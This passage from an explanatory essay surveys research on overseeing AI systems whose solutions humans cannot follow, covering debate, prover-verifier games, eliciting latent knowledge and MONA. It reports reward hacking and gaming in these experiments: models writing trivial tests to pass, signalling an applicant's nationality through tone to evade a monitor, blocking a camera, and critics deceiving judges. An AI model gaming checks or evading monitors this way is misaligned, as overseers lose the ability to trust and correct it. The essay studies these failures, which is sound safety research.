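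Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 people), while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but that group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups finished about nine percentage points apart, which could easily be chance with so few people in each. More than two in five people were still wrong after reading a debate.

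Groups did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy.

AI judges varied widely in the same experiments. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When seven copies of one model discussed their verdicts, copies in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (16.5%) than an incorrect one (8.6%). In groups of different models, those in the minority gave up an incorrect answer more often than a correct one. An overseer who wants several AI opinions is therefore better off asking different models than asking the same model several times.

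### Training a model against a critic

Most of these experiments measure how well a judge picks an answer after a debate. Irving and colleagues wanted debates to supply the reward during training, when models can learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic would prevent this.

The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique written by the Gemini model itself. The Gemini model was rewarded for the critique if it convinced the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge was not given the correct answers in either version.

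Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy first rose and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers instead reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is modest, but the stability could matter a great deal, because on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't see when accuracy has started to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

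In early runs, the critic learned to write very long critiques, which the judge tended to believe, and it soon won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this problem, but it also prevents the critic from properly explaining a subtle flaw, and the flaws in an unfamiliar solution may need the most explanation.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate improved a model's accuracy, but the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A human overseer who can't follow a solution can't easily tell whether a critic meets that condition.

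### What happens as the gap in ability grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how much more capable a system can become before these methods fail. The study used four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and measured general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games out of eleven.

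They first measured how success in each game changed with ability, then used the trends to estimate how well people could oversee a much stronger system through a chain of models. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. These are their estimates for a total gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
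|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Prevent an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The 51.7% estimate for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The estimates for the other games are much lower, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those games. All these estimates fall further as the gap grows.

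A chain of overseers helps because each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, the chain has only a 59% chance. Engels and colleagues found that more steps helped when added ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. This was true in debate, where more capable judges chose better but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, added ability helped the attacker more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked.

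The exact percentages are a poor guide to present systems because the models are from 2025 or earlier, the researchers instructed them to be deceptive, and the ratings of general ability came from people's preferences between chatbots. The researchers also assumed that the two debaters in the debate game really opposed each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

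A stronger system might also learn what its overseers want even though they sometimes judge its work wrongly. Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training a large model on labels from a much smaller one, which stood in for the human overseer and got some labels wrong. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two models this training closed. For example, the gap is 30 percentage points if the small model scores 60% and the large one would score 90% when trained on correct labels. If the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the training has closed half the gap.

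On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers. They suggest this works because the large model already understands the task, so the labels mainly have to indicate which part of its knowledge people want it to use.

AI agents have since done some of the research on the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning earlier methods by hand on a set of chat responses, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a full-size commercial model, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

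The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct answers, which a real overseer would not be able to do. They also exploited patterns in the data. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher.

This approach could help with strange solutions because it lets a system be right where its overseer is wrong. But the overseer still has to decide what to do when the two disagree. In the experiments, researchers could check the correct answers to see whether the large model had fixed a mistake or made a new one. An overseer who can't follow the solution can see only that the system disagrees with them.

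### Missing facts and missing concepts

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were not allowed to read the stories, but they understood the questions and would have understood the stories too, so a single quotation could settle a dispute. Quoting part of the air conditioner's blueprint would not help Yudkowsky's tenth-century observer, who lacks the concepts needed to understand it.

A debater can teach the judge some concepts quickly. To evaluate the plan for closing the bridge, the judge has to understand that drivers keep changing routes until no other route is faster. Alice can explain this in a sentence, and the judge can check the resulting journey times with simple arithmetic. Other concepts take years to learn, so no debater can explain them in the few hundred words a typical debate allows.

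None of these experiments separates judges' missing concepts from their other disadvantages. The judges in both studies led by Kenton were often less skilled than the models they judged, but a weak mathematician can know every concept in a problem and still make mistakes. The study by Carro and colleagues comes closer, because its participants knew little about the subjects and the researchers hid no text from them. But the claims were mostly about facts that an outsider could understand, such as whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues also say that their questions did not require long chains of reasoning.

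The most relevant evidence comes from Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, although the debates weren't designed to isolate this problem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of far more answers than they can support, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson could check at every step. An expert's concepts make the argument much shorter. The expert may also trust those concepts because of long experience, which is hard to turn into an argument.

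The same problem could be much worse with an AI system. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in a form an AI system can judge but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. If the human version needed the cube of the number of steps, for instance, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. The debaters could then explore only a tiny part of the human version, which would make obfuscated arguments a danger.

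A direct test would give two groups of judges the same complete evidence and the same debates, but teach only one group the relevant concept beforehand. If the untaught group did nearly as well, debate could make up for a missing concept. Researchers could then use harder concepts to find out where debate stops working. They would also need to include convincing false arguments that use the concept, because if every explanation were true, a judge who believed anything that sounded expert would do well.

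Until somebody runs such a test, we have more reason to trust debate when the disagreement depends on something the judge can observe, such as whether the air conditioner blows cold air. If the debaters disagree about what will happen in 30 years, the judge may have to understand the concept before the debate can help.

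## Can explanations make unfamiliar solutions understandable?

An overseer who lacks the concept behind a solution could try to learn it from an AI system, which can teach with examples and take more time than a debate allows. But a system that is good at explaining sound solutions may be just as good at making unsound ones look right.

### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched it for ideas that people don't use and taught some of them to four grandmasters. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all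 of whom have held world titles.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers, which it uses to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. A search then explores possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, *v*, one for each number. They score how strongly a position shows the concept by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

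To find the weights, the researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with clearly worse lines from the same search. They looked for a list with few non-zero weights that scored the preferred line higher at every step. For plans that are good because they avoid something, the preferred line had to score lower instead. The positions came from AlphaZero's own games, at points where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move.

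This produced many candidates, most of them familiar or useless. The researchers first checked whether each concept was teachable. They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. Requiring such a "student" eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. A useful concept had to help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did.

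Next, they checked whether the concept was new. They ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and tried to reconstruct the concept's weights from the patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A concept that passes this check fits AlphaZero's play better than recorded human play, but a human may still have thought of it before.

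Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
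|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, a rise this large would happen by chance about one time in 40. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. A standard error that small would make the evidence much stronger, but given how the gains were spread over the 13 concepts, the usual formula gives at least about 0.3.

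After seeing several of AlphaZero's solutions, the players may also have simply learned to look for odder moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely look for hidden ideas. A control group that studied one set of concepts and took the test on another would have helped to show whether this happened. With four players, the experiment is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say.

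One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, so in one continuation White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

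Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but combining the two in this kind of position was unfamiliar. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn some solutions they would not have foreseen, but it is little evidence on whether some ideas are permanently beyond human understanding. The researchers also warn that their descriptions of the concepts may miss part of what matters, so the players may have learned more from the examples than anyone could fully state.

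Learning from AlphaZero's examples has a drawback for oversight, because AlphaZero also supplied the test answers. If it had a blind spot like KataGo's failure to protect a ring of stones, players could learn the same mistake and still score well on the test. They would discover the mistake only by playing against an opponent who knew how to exploit it.

### What Go players learned from programs

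Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs since AlphaGo's victories. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*). They found that after superhuman programs appeared, players made better decisions and also played more moves that nobody had recorded before.

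A second study, the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, examined nearly 750,000 moves and reported that professionals made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by a program. The gains were largest early in the game, where players can memorise good sequences. A player who has memorised a sequence may not know why it works, or what to do when an opponent departs from it.

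Neither study had a comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training could explain part of the improvement. Programs also graded the moves, so a player who copied a program would score well even where the program was wrong. Still, the programs are much stronger than the players, so most of the improvement is probably real. This shows that people can learn strange solutions through years of practice, even ones that nobody can fully put into words, like AlphaGo's move 37.

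### Explanations that help people check, and explanations that persuade

An explanation helps an overseer check a solution if it makes them more likely to accept sound solutions than unsound ones. It merely persuades if it makes them more likely to accept both. Suppose half of a system's solutions are sound, and consider three imaginary overseers:

| | Sound solutions accepted | Unsound solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are sound |
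|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Checkable explanation | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Both kinds of explanation can make overseers feel that they understand, so asking them how well they understand won't distinguish the two. A better test uses solutions already known to be sound or unsound, and pairs the unsound ones with the most convincing explanations available.

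The tenth-century observer of the air conditioner might be persuaded that the box "drives out the hot air", but it would be more useful to explain that a gas gets hotter when squeezed and cooler when it expands. The observer could test the claim about squeezing by pushing a tight piston into a tube and feeling the tube get warm. That wouldn't prove that the machine works, but it would confirm one of the facts the machine depends on. A false explanation would probably fail such a test at some point.

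### Training models to show work that people can check

AI safety researchers use *legibility* to mean how easily an overseer can follow and check a solution. A legible solution doesn't have to show how the system found the answer. A mathematician may discover a theorem through years of false starts and then write a two-page proof, which is all readers need to check the result.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how rewarding only correct answers during training affects legibility. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training the solutions became largely unintelligible.

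OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which 75 people judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They were slower with the trained model's solutions than with those of the model it started from, and they made nearly twice as many errors. The training didn't reward the model for confusing people, but it didn't reward readable solutions either.

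To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they called the *prover*, against a much smaller *verifier*. The training alternated between two phases:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier rated highly.

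The sneaky solutions then became training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next. To succeed in the sneaky role, the prover had to find subtler errors, while in the helpful role it had to show more clearly that a correct answer was correct.

One sneaky solution calculated how much paint would cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. The correct answer is 2.875 gallons, so three one-gallon cans are enough. The solution got the division wrong, giving 3.25, and rounded up to four cans. The remaining steps were correct, and a reader in a hurry could easily miss the error.

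By the end of training, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, although the model now solved many more problems. This was surprising because the training had used only a small verifier and no human judgements of clarity. However, the model's own accuracy rose only about half as much as it had with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracy as 60% with this training and 80% with training for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

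The method worked when the verifier was about a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by the computing used to train each. With a verifier a tenth that size, training became unstable and produced rambling nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures. If the pattern is real, a stand-in for human overseers has to be weaker than the system it checks but able to follow a good explanation.

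They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. Repeating this for several rounds made the verifier harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The result about people comes from a flawed pilot study with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order and may have improved with practice or become tired, so it is only weak evidence that legibility requires rewarding the prover for being right as well as convincing.

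The main experiment is also limited because its problems were easy and its judges would probably have done better with more time. The method needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which solutions to reward in which role. Those answers are usually missing for strange solutions, so developers would have to train on problems they can solve and hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to harder ones. The experiment did not test whether it does.

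### Separating the solution from its explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the accuracy loss came from using the same text to help the model think and to help people check its work. Kim and Lee separated these two purposes by training one model to solve problems and a second, the "translator", to rewrite the first model's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. If the original answer was wrong, the translator lost reward for making it especially convincing.

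The solver was right on 57.0% of new problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, so translation caused almost no loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee's version of the older method reached only 22.3%, although they note that it had no separate space to reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score. The translated solutions generally looked shorter and better organised, but the researchers did not test whether people could check them more easily.

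Other evidence suggests that models do not automatically become easier to follow as they improve. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected more than 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models. They gave two much weaker models longer and longer portions of each piece and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer.

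More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so an accurate model can also write helpful reasoning. The most helpful models often wrote long, repetitive reasoning, which might tire a human reader. Helping a weaker model finish a problem is different from helping it catch an error. Roytburg and colleagues found that the two were somewhat related for mathematics and logic, and less so for questions that depend on facts.

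### The diamond in the vault

A system may have information that appears in neither its solution nor its explanation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem of getting a system to disclose such information honestly.

In one example, a vault protects a diamond. One part of an AI system, the predictor, learns to forecast what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's locks, doors and other machinery. Another part searches for actions after which the predictor forecasts that the cameras will show the diamond still in place. The best plan may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

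Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it even though the camera still shows a diamond. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* gives the example of someone putting a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. To predict the image correctly, the predictor has to take the screen into account. In that sense, it has information that the diamond may be gone, which a person watching the camera lacks.

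The obvious remedy is to train a third part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor knows. People show it many situations, ask whether the diamond is in the vault, and reward the answers they believe are right. Two very different reporters could do well in this training:

- The *direct translator* answers according to what the predictor knows about the diamond.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the evidence, and gives that answer.

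Suppose the training uses 1,000 situations, and in ten of them tampering fools the people who write the answers. The direct translator's answers match theirs 990 times and the human simulator's match all 1,000 times, so training favours the wrong reporter. If the trainers find and remove the ten mistakes, both reporters match people's answers in all 990 remaining cases. More examples of the same kind won't help, because people can supply correct answers only where they know the truth, and in those cases the two reporters give the same answers.

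Which reporter training produces then depends on something else, such as which is easier to learn. The direct translator might be easier, because it only has to extract something the predictor has already computed. But the predictor may represent the vault very differently from the way people do, with nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond is there". Translating that representation could then be harder than imitating a person's beliefs.

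Better cameras and more careful inspectors would catch more tampering, but the same problem remains for any plan that fools them too. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so for each proposal they tried to describe a situation in which training would still produce a human simulator. Favouring reporters that use little computation, for example, fails if translating the predictor's concepts takes more computation than simulating a person.

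Later researchers have looked for the truth inside a model without relying on human answers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched a language model's internal numbers for a pattern that gave opposite values to a statement and its negation, since the two can't both be true. They could often use this pattern to tell true statements from false ones. But a person's beliefs about the diamond can be just as consistent as the truth. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that such a search can instead find another prominent feature of the text, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in it.

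Another approach is to train a model to leave information out of its answers, then test whether researchers can recover it. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They could usually still recover the right answer from simple measurements of the models' internal numbers. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they had this information. One of the most effective ways to recover the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply for it.

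These experiments show that a model's statements can differ from what it has worked out, and that people can sometimes recover what it worked out. But the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell which methods worked, and the hidden facts were easy to state in human terms. With a vault plan that nobody understands, people would not know the right answer, and the facts behind the plan would not be easy to state in human terms.

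Christiano has since explored the less demanding goal of noticing when a prediction has an unusual cause. Ordinarily, the predictor predicts an image of a diamond because light from a real diamond reaches the camera. If it predicts the same image for a different reason, an alarm could go off even if nobody can identify the reason. The alarm might catch the screen in front of the lens, but it could also go off for a sound plan that protects the diamond in a new way. The overseer would still have to find out which had happened.

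## Should a system be limited to solutions its overseers can foresee?

Overseers could avoid having to judge solutions they don't understand by letting a system take a step only if they can see in advance why it is worth taking. The system could still propose ideas the overseers would never have had, but not ideas whose value only the system can see.

Paul Christiano suggested an early version in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He imagines an agent that estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Ought (2022), a research organisation, argued for judging a system by how it works instead of by its results. Developers could then train it on tasks whose results take years to arrive, and it couldn't earn reward by gaming the measure of results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at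 Google DeepMind described the best-tested version in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

### How MONA works

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards as well as its immediate one. If a chess program sacrifices a pawn and wins 30 moves later, training makes it more likely to repeat that sacrifice. A system can therefore discover long plans that nobody taught it. Some of these may be plans for reward hacking, in which an early step makes a later score easier to get.

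Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. An overseer rates the tests, and the program earns a reward for passing them. The overseer can tell whether each test is correct, but has only a rough idea of whether the tests cover the whole task. The rewards might look like this:

| | Overseer's rating of the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
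| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training reinforces the model's choice of tests according to the total reward, so the model learns to write trivial tests. It learns to write thorough ones under MONA, which reinforces that choice according to the overseer's rating alone. The overseer only has to rate thorough tests slightly higher, even if they don't realise that trivial tests make cheating easy. If they rated both kinds equally, training wouldn't favour either, and the model's choice would depend on its existing habits.

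If a task has *n* steps with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, ordinary training favours the first action that maximises the expected value of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ. MONA favours the one that maximises *r*₁ + *a*₁, where *a*₁ is the overseer's approval, an advance estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. It does the same at every later step. This training is short-sighted (myopic), but the system can still learn long plans if each step looks promising to the overseer, because the approval takes later steps into account.

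The overseer must not base approval on what an action turned out to cause. If they approved whatever had led to a high score, they would reintroduce the later rewards, and MONA would become ordinary training. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the overseer may instead use the system's own explanation, a forecast, or thousands of hours of research into the likely consequences.

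### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In the first, they gave a Gemini model the programming task. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very simple tests, then wrote programs that passed them but did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the unseen ones. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had to tell the model to program badly so that training could improve it.

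In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The model given ordinary training avoided the penalty and still made nearly perfect decisions by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The model trained with MONA scored about 70%, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

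Cheating returned in the loan task when the researchers based approval on results. They let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and approved summaries that led the copy to the right decision. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries.

In the third task, a program had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but each box earned a point, so the program could score twice by first blocking the camera. The researchers varied the horizon, which is how many steps ahead rewards counted. With a horizon of one step, as in MONA, the program behaved as intended. Once the horizon was long enough to include the extra point, it learned to block the camera. When the approval contained random errors, the program needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons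 it still did well without cheating. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in a podcast interview that systematic errors might do more damage than random ones (Filan, 2025).

A longer horizon usually makes a system more capable, but developers can't assume that each extra step of foresight will improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths. The first has rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in turn, and the second has −1, 10 and −100. A system that counts only the first reward takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. A system that counts the first two rewards compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91.

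Training with MONA led to less measured reward in the programming and loan tasks, but the lost reward would have come from cheating. The experiments therefore don't show how much useful performance MONA would sacrifice on a task where some strange strategies are good.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reused the grid task to test an imperfect overseer. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, the program never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best of these runs, the program also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

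Heath's result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because a program that nearly always fails has little chance to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the program might become competent or learn to cheat.

Even with a good overseer, MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering the overseer or writing a program that just lists the expected answers. Filan also described how multi-step cheating could survive. Suppose a system proposes an unusual company structure that will make large profits through fraud. An overseer who doesn't foresee the profits has no reason to approve, and one who sees the fraud will refuse. But an overseer who predicts the profits and misses the fraud will approve. Lindner agreed that this could happen, for example if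 the overseer relied on a prediction market whose traders cared only about the final score, but he thought such partial foresight would be uncommon.

### What the limit gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method gives up incomprehensible plans that would have worked very well. They think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for the method to produce AlphaGo's move 37. Similarly, the humans in Conitzer's example could take only actions that ants would recognise, so they could not treat the fungus that was killing the colonies.

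Limiting a system to solutions its overseers can foresee probably loses the most where results are easy to measure but methods are hard to follow. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of processor design. Engineers can easily measure a chip's size and power use, but approving each step of its layout takes detailed expert knowledge. A strange metal pattern like those from Sengupta's group might fail every such review and still perform best in tests.

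A developer who limits its system to solutions its overseers can foresee may lose to one who doesn't. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses the term "alignment tax" for the performance lost by using a safer method, and warns that pressure to deploy the most capable model can discourage developers from using such methods. Suppose strange solutions let one company improve its products by 8% a year, while a cautious rival manages 5%. After ten years, the first company's products are about a third better than its rival's. Some of its strange solutions will fail, but customers may still choose its products if the failures mostly hurt other people.

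Farquhar and colleagues hope that a coalition will agree to build systems that are good enough rather than as powerful as possible, but they call this a gamble. When a reader asked in early 2025 why companies had not already adopted MONA, Shah replied that it often lowers measured reward and that there was not yet much serious reward hacking to prevent. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that reward hacking became increasingly evident during 2025. It cites a test in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts, and in 70% when asked not to. This evidence strengthens the case for changing how developers train models, although some of the cheating may take only one step.

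### Approving an idea without being able to invent it

The limit reduces a system's usefulness less than it might seem to, because recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. Lindner told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it is excellent, though he would never have come up with it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using this ability. Overseers can ask whether a step looks useful, assuming the system will carry on from there. Approving only steps that would help them finish the task themselves rules out too much.

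Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a system trained this way can surpass its overseer. For example, if a driver can say exactly how long the rest of a journey would take them from any junction, a system that always takes the road the driver rates best will arrive at least as soon as the driver would have, and often sooner. The proof assumes that the overseer's estimates are accurate and that training works perfectly.

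Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that move 37 was beyond human approval. Lee took it seriously immediately, and a panel of top players might have approved it after some thought. But people came to appreciate some of the Go programs' new opening moves only after playing out about ten more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that amateur. This would give a direct estimate of how much the limit reduces performance, at least in Go.

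Overseers' ability to recognise good ideas helps most with solutions they didn't foresee but find convincing once they see them. It helps much less with solutions that still seem unconvincing, like the air conditioner's blueprint, unless the system can explain the missing facts in a way the overseers can check.

### Rules between allowing everything and foreseeing everything

An overseer can require solutions it can foresee in some cases and rely on other evidence in the rest. Suppose a system proposes a footbridge that leans to one side and has no supports where engineers expect them. It also proposes that towns set their sales tax each month by drawing a number from a hat, and predicts that this will reduce unemployment. Nobody can see why either idea would work.

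| Rule | Odd bridge | Odd tax policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only what overseers can foresee | Refuse | Refuse |
| Also accept what proof or testing supports | Build it if calculations and load tests succeed | Refuse for now, since no test covers the national effects |
| Require foreseeability only where harm is irreversible | Build and load it while empty, but keep the public off until engineers understand how it could fail | Allow small tax changes, but none that might ruin many businesses |
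| Begin with small reversible trials | Put a short version in a closed park | Try it in 20 towns for a year |

Testing works well for the bridge because engineers can calculate the forces in every part and load it with more weight than any crowd would, without knowing why the system chose that shape. But tests cover only the dangers somebody thought of. London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened in 2000 because walking crowds made it sway sideways in a way its designers had not allowed for.

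The tax policy is harder to test. Suppose 20 towns try it and 20 similar towns don't. If unemployment normally varies between towns by about one percentage point, a difference of less than about 0.6 points between the two groups' averages could easily be chance. Shoppers may also drive to whichever town has the lowest tax that month, an effect that would disappear if the whole country adopted the policy. An economist could prove that the policy works in a mathematical model, but the proof wouldn't show whether the model resembles the country.

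Irreversible harm calls for a stricter rule. Suppose a proposal has a 20% chance of being sound, with a benefit of 100 if it is and a harm of 900 if it isn't. Adopting it outright has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 900 = −700. Suppose people instead try it at 1% of full scale and adopt it fully only if the trial reveals no problem. If the trial always exposes an unsound proposal, the harm from one is only 9, and the expected value is about 13. But if the trial misses one unsound proposal in ten, the expected value falls to about −58. The trial must expose more than 98% of unsound proposals for this plan to be worthwhile. If people could undo most of the damage, so that the full harm was only 100, exposing about 76% would be enough.

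AI researchers have proposed similar rules for the systems themselves. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk by John Schulman, proposes a "leash", under which a system asks for human approval before any consequential action. The system enforces this limit itself, so it has to recognise which actions are consequential. Lindner recommends letting a system trained with MONA take steps as large as possible, provided that within a single step it could not do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't reverse. Ought describes a compromise in which people select several actions that look about equally good, and a predictor nobody understands then chooses among them. This could capture some of the predictor's extra insight, but the predictor could never choose an option that people had ruled out.

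Under any of these rules, overseers can consider the benefit and the harm of a solution separately. They cannot see why a tax lottery would create jobs, but they can roughly estimate the worst that a half-point change in one town's sales tax could do. If they can put a reliable limit on the harm, they don't need to understand the benefit before allowing a trial. They can't do this for a new organism that can reproduce and spread, so in that case it is safer to allow only solutions they can foresee, even if that means losing a sound one.

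### Can people be in charge of work they don't understand?

These rules let people accept some work without understanding it, and the amount of such work could grow as systems improve. *What Success Might Look Like* argues that people could still be in charge. In its example, Alice runs a company whose superintelligent AI does research far beyond her comprehension. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night preparing demonstrations of how the work will affect people. She questions him for hours, and they settle on a few decisions for her to make.

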